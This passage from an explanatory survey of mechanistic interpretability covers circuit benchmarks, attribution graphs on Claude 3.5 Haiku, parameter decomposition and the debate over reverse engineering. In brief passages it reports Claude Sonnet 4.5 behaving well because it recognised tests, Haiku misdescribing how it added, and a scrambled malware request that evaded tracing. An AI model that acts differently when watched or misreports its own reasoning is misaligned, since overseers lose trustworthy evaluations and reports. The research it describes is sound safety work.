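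A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means these circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR, and that large circuits dominate the score. A random ranking gets about 0.25, only because faithfulness rises between half of the model and all of it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method with the Matryoshka circuits that Arora and colleagues had released for whole components. Their method swaps sets of components together, from large sets to smaller ones, which can reveal the joint effect of a component and its backup. Across the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, CMD averaged 0.24 for their circuits and 0.92 for the Matryoshka circuits. Random circuits averaged about 0.73 in the original benchmark, although those consisted of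 edges. By this measure, the method behind the top-ranked entry reproduces the model's behavior very poorly. Yet its circuits became faithful at smaller sizes, so they scored better when the researchers gave small circuits more weight and counted any faithfulness above 1 as 1.

The choice of summary score can even reverse the ranking of two individual circuits. In one example on Qwen3-1.7B, one faithfulness curve rose early, while the other stayed at zero until the circuit contained about 1% of the heads, then rose above 1. The later-rising curve had a better CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD. The early-rising curve scored higher, 0.76 against 0.59, on a score that gives more weight to small circuits.

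Searching over sets also gave only a small improvement. A separate comparison tested attention heads across 15 combinations of model and task. Removing the circuits found by the set-based method, with its default settings, gave a damage score of 0.65, against 0.64 for exact patching of one head at a time. After subtracting damage to other tasks, the scores were 0.48 and 0.47. The set-based method was faster on Llama-3.1-8B, taking at most 16 minutes per task, compared with 97 for exact patching. Interactions can badly distort the ranking of particular heads, as they do for name movers and their backups, but on these tasks they rarely changed the average result by much.

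### From one prompt template to other inputs

A circuit's scores apply to the prompts researchers tested. The benchmark's hidden test for the name-filling task uses new names and objects, a much smaller change than a new kind of sentence. Hanna and colleagues went further and tested the greater-than circuit on other prompts, again replacing everything outside the circuit.

| Prompt | Performance that the original circuit retained |
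|---|---|
| The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17 | 98.8% |
| A price that ranges from 1732 to 17… dollars | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17 | 67.8% |

For the number sequence, the model also relied on MLP 7 and two more heads. Adding them to the circuit raised the figure to 90.3%. The original circuit was therefore useful beyond its template, but finding the missing components required new patching experiments.

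Arora and colleagues found similar overlap in Llama-3.1-8B. A ranking of components from one arithmetic task often worked on another, and the same two heads ranked high in tasks about subtraction, addition and months. Rankings transferred better between tasks whose rankings were more alike.

A circuit can also be active where it gives the wrong answer, or inactive where it would help. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small still uses the same circuit and favours numbers above 32. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it repeats 32, using different heads and MLPs. Faithfulness on the original template measures how well the circuit works on those prompts, not what makes the model use it, so it would not have predicted either failure.

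## Graphs of interacting features and weight parts

A circuit made of whole heads and MLP layers can show that MLP 10 helps GPT-2 small compare years, but it doesn't separate that job from the many others the layer does. Attribution graphs use much smaller parts, called learned features, and trace how they affect one another, and finally the output, on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known version, developed at Anthropic on an 18-layer model. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

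### A stand-in for the MLP layers

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns the features that enter it into those that leave it. A transcoder receives the same input as the MLP layer and learns to produce the same output with only a few active features.

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k, E holds the reading weights and D the writing weights, then:

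feature activations at layer k: aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

MLP output at layer k ≈ Σⱼ Dⱼ→ₖ aⱼ, for j = 1 to k

JumpReLU keeps any number above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training penalises inaccuracy and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the model strengthens its Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the graph hides that process.

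When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original model had completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. But a replacement that predicts a different token half the time can't explain a particular answer, so they correct it separately for each prompt.

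### From a prompt to a graph

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder. At every layer and position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's version.
3. Hold the attention weights, normalisation factors and error terms fixed, so that each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts.
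4. Calculate what each active feature, input token and error term contributes to every later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the graph by discarding the parts with little influence on the output.
6. Group features that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes", by hand.
7. Change the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The error terms guarantee that the corrected stand-in gives exactly the model's output, whether or not the graph is right. Evidence for the graph therefore has to come from the last step.

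A source feature's contribution to a target is its activation multiplied by the weight that connects the two. Here are made-up numbers for a feature that promotes the word "Austin".

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Error term | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 4.5 |

The graph divides the total of 4.5 among its sources, but these contributions don't predict what happens when a researcher removes a source. Suppose the feature's threshold is 3.5. Without the Texas feature the input falls to 2.5, and without "say a capital" it falls to 3.0. Either way the feature switches off and the whole 4.5 is lost, so both sources are needed.

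Pruning has to account for indirect influence as well. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the contributions and rescale them so that the inputs to each part add up to 1. If A is the table of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + …

In the example, Texas supplies 2.0 of a total of 4.5, a share of 0.44, and Dallas directly supplies a share of 0.11. If Dallas also supplies 90% of the input to Texas, its total influence is 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.51. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten parts and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. On one prompt about an acronym, the default pruning setting kept 55 parts, with a completeness score of 0.70, and a looser setting kept 236 parts, with a score of 0.87.

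### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of some capital. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the two-step reasoning operates alongside a shortcut.

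Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to negative values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged, and the model completed the sentence with words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

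A strong intervention can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use, as with activation patching. The swap to California alone doesn't rule this out, and swaps to places outside the United States required stronger interventions. The suppression tests make the two-step account more convincing because each one affected the branch it targeted and left the other mostly intact.

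The same graph includes late features that lower the score of "Austin" just when it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but aren't sure of their role. These features resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

### Planning a rhyme

In another test, Haiku had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

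Instead, the graph led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the word at the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also influenced words earlier in the line by activating features for comparisons, which promoted "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead.

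The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the second line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In one poem, whose first line described the moon's gentle light, the model originally ended the second line with "night", but with the "green" features injected it ended with a meadow's "verdant green". In the carrot poem, the same kind of intervention at any other token had no effect on the final word. Reading or changing activations only at the last word would therefore have missed the plan.

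This is good evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

### Adding without carrying

Haiku's graph for adding 36 and 59 shows two parallel calculations. One combines "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, which it doesn't seem to have done.

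The 6-and-9 features are an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum. Ameisen and colleagues show with a short argument why some such step is necessary. Suppose a feature adds up one amount f for the first number and another amount g for the second, and activates when the total is above zero. Then:

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

If the feature activates for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one on the right must then be positive, so the feature also activates for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4. No feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so the model needs several features over more than one step.

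The interventions only partly fit the simple explanation that, when researchers suppress the feature for one number's last digit, the model adds the other number's last digit to itself. Suppressing the feature for the 6 in 36 made the model answer 98, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the feature for the 9 in 59 should then have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. Both interventions changed the last digit but not the tens digit, which supports the claim that the two calculations are separate.

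Addition also shows how easily researchers mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on ordinary text examples, but it represented "6 plus 9". They could correct the label because they could check every sum of two numbers up to 99. Topics such as refusals have no comparable list of all possible inputs.

### How often the graphs give an answer

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

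Tracing fails on some of the other prompts because of the error terms. These feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so a path that reaches one ends there. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. The transcoder had learned from more typical text, and almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This failure matters for safety because people trying to get around a model's training often use unusual text.

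The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when those features are needed to explain an answer. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a familiar name wrongly suppresses them, the model may invent an answer, and the graph for that answer won't show the suppressed features. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin".

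Like SAE features, the features in these graphs can be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Grouping features by hand helps with a single prompt but makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

Even a transcoder with no error could reach the right output by a different route from the model's. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The two had a rank correlation of 0.72, so the graph is a useful guide to which connections matter. When they made the same change in the corrected stand-in and in the real model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably from layer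 to layer, especially in the sizes of the effects.

The tests on individual examples are less strict. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their method also fixes the activations within that range, so some effects on other features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, which this problem doesn't affect.

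In these 2025 tests, transcoder features did much better on every measure than MLP neurons with their weak activations set to zero. Later arguments for using neurons put that result in doubt.

### Explaining where attention looks

Because the original graphs hold attention fixed, they show which information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues write that this makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

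They give an induction example much like the one about Dr Quell. A text mentions Aunt Sally, "Aunt" appears again later, and Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows a direct connection from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It leaves out the first "Aunt", although that word is why Haiku attends to "Sally".

A method from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fills this gap. If a query and a key are each a sum of features, their attention score is a sum over pairs of features:

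score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (strength of query feature i) × (strength of key feature j) × (fᵢ · M gⱼ)

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the directions of the two features, and M combines the query and key steps as before. Further terms cover the parts of the vectors that the features don't capture. If each position has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers list the largest first. The method also records how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

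One group of heads marks "Sally" as a word that followed "Aunt" by linking "first name" features with features for a title before a name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

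They had to do this in 3–10% of the model's heads. When they kept the attention of all the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally" to compensate, as in other cases of self-repair.

For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the original graph showed only that the model answered B because of features at option B. The new method found heads that attend to features for "correct answer" on the year 1945. In a French prompt for the opposite of "petit", the model used heads that link "opposite" features with adjectives.

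Softmax divides a fixed total of attention among positions, so an explanation may also need to include why a head gave little attention to other positions. The method calculates scores for those positions too, but researchers still have to look for the important ones by hand. It also uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders. This lets researchers follow individual heads, but the contributions through MLP layers are no longer exact sums and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

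Researchers outside Anthropic can now make such graphs with *circuit-tracer*, a free library the company announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), along with a website for exploring the results. According to its documentation, the library also lets users set features to new values and observe how the output changes. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the research group EleutherAI released a separate library, and that *circuit-tracer* supports Google's Gemma-2-2B, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B. These models are small, but anyone can repeat experiments on them, unlike with Claude.

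### Dividing up the weights

Transcoders imitate what a model computes. Parameter decomposition instead divides the model's own weights into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part has rank one, so it detects a single direction v in its input and writes a single direction u to its output. For an input x, it adds (v · x) u. If x has nothing along v, the part adds nothing, so removing it for that input does not change the output. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can also handle superposition.

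For example, one way to split the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is into a part with v = (1, 1) and u = (1.5, 1.5) and a part with v = (1, −1) and u = (0.5, −0.5).

| Input | First part adds | Second part adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (2, 1) |

The matrix also splits into its two columns, but then the first two inputs would each need both parts. If those are the usual inputs, the split in the table gives a shorter explanation.

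Bushnaq and colleagues train the parts to add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible. As few parts as possible should be necessary on any one input, and the model should still work when any combination of the unnecessary parts is partly or fully removed.

The last requirement is needed because supposedly unnecessary parts may only be cancelling one another out. For example, 20 such parts might form ten pairs, with one member of each pair adding 1 to a score and the other subtracting 1. Removing all 20 would leave the score unchanged. Removing each with a probability of one half would typically change it by about 2. The worst choice is to remove every part that adds and keep every part that subtracts, which would change the score by 10, but a random test would select that combination only about once in a million tries.

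An earlier version of the method removed parts at random. The new one, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for the most damaging removals and trains the parts to withstand them. This also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one text needs parts 1 and 2 and another needs parts 2 and 3, a model with all three parts should handle both.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into parts. In their comparison, these parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, split less often into narrow variants, and gave a better balance between accuracy and the number of parts used. So far, these results come from the method's developers and one very small model.

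The method is most distinctive in attention layers, where parts typically span several heads. They can do so because one large matrix produces the queries for all the heads in a layer. Suppose there are two heads with two query numbers each, and a part writes u = (1, 0, 0.5, 0). The first two numbers go to one head and the last two to the other, so the part affects both.

Bushnaq and colleagues found, for example, that attention to the previous token was distributed in this way. The earlier account of induction attributed this behaviour to a single previous-token head, but in this model explaining any one head would explain only part of it. Another pair of parts detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". One part responds to the verb in the queries and the other contributes to the keys, so neither can detect the phrase alone.

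Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how parts interact when the model chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her" and when it closes brackets. As a further test, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions, and they report that the edit worked predictably. An edit is better evidence than the fact edits described earlier when a researcher correctly predicts its effects in advance, though they call this one a proof of concept.

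Bushnaq and colleagues object to transcoders because their functions differ in form from those in the network. This makes it hard to relate a graph to the actual weights, to plan a precise edit, or to predict what the model will do on unfamiliar text. They title one section "Explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs". An attribution graph records how much each part contributed on one prompt, while a computational graph gives the operations that produce the contributions on any prompt. In the Austin table, the contributions make up the attribution graph, and the threshold of 3.5 is part of the computational graph.

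Researchers who split a network's weights into parts also use attribution graphs to study how those parts interact, so their method doesn't avoid the problem entirely. But the parts add up to the real weights, and the network's nonlinear functions stay in place, so a researcher can trace the graph back to the network's computation. This is much harder with a transcoder.

### Training a model to have small circuits

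It may be easier to train a model that is simple to take apart than to take apart an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on computer code and forced almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

The researchers then removed everything that a model didn't need for a particular task. Much less remained than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. Each neuron has a clear meaning, but the model needs both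 neurons and the attention head to close the quotation.

A model with sparse weights predicts text less well than a dense model of the same size, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The circuits also come from a model built to be understood, so they show how a transformer can do a task, but not how Claude or GPT does it. Parameter decomposition works on existing models, which is harder but matters for models in use.

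### The dispute over full reverse engineering

All these methods still explain only isolated behaviours, mostly in small models, and some researchers doubt that these explanations will ever add up to an understanding of a whole model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, which meteorologists and psychologists study without tracking every molecule or neuron. The article recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can detect and change without knowing how the model computes them.

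It also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to work with, perhaps a paragraph, must leave out exceptions, because a model's weights can take up terabytes. Dangerous behaviour often occurs in exceptional cases.

This argument is weaker against explanations of single answers. The Dallas graph, for example, doesn't need to include what the model knows about cooking. The argument is much stronger if the goal is to guarantee that a model will behave safely on texts nobody has tried. The scrambled request for malware was such a case, and the graph failed there. Lindsey and colleagues concede that a faithful description seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

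The commentary also notes that models often keep working after researchers remove whole layers. It concludes that the organisation of the components reveals more than the components do in isolation. Researchers who draw attribution graphs agree, and they use the graphs to study that organisation. The commentary calls the returns from a decade of such research "roughly nonexistent", but its list of disappointing methods leaves out attribution graphs, which had appeared seven weeks earlier.

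Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a more moderate conclusion in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had given up complete reverse engineering in favour of problems that matter directly for safety, and now measures progress on concrete test tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs by standard measures such as reconstruction error, but learned little about whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but found this was mostly false.

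Nanda and colleagues take their main example of the new approach from Anthropic. In safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need to explain how the model recognises a test. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that full reverse engineering could succeed with more time, and they don't think everyone should stop working on it.

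Critics of this change worry about what the test tasks will reward. A commenter on the announcement argues that curiosity drives most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 response, argues that interpretability methods require more resources than simple ones but have to beat them on the same measures, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it produces any understanding.

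Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities too. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team's main goal had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work that could help safety within 18 months and to descriptions of models at other levels of detail. It changed partly because newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less, and partly because models have misbehaved in real use and the causes need investigating.

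Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text is going better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders helped with a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Anthropic now uses similar tools to support monitors on its products, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

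Two of the laboratory teams that invested most in full reverse engineering now expect better results for safety from other work, at least in the near future. Their decisions do not show that full reverse engineering is impossible.

Lindsey and colleagues had already responded to the argument for simpler methods in 2025. They argue that a probe can test an idea about a model with little effort, but a researcher has to think of the idea first, and this will get harder as models become more capable. Graphs can suggest mechanisms that nobody was looking for. When the method works, they say, a trained researcher can often spot the key steps within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

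The researchers did not record their guesses in advance, so the claim that the graphs surprised them rests on their own judgement. Their best evidence is the rhyming couplet, because they expected the model to improvise and instead found a plan. When text descriptions of activations later showed the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6, researchers already knew from the graphs to look at the line break.
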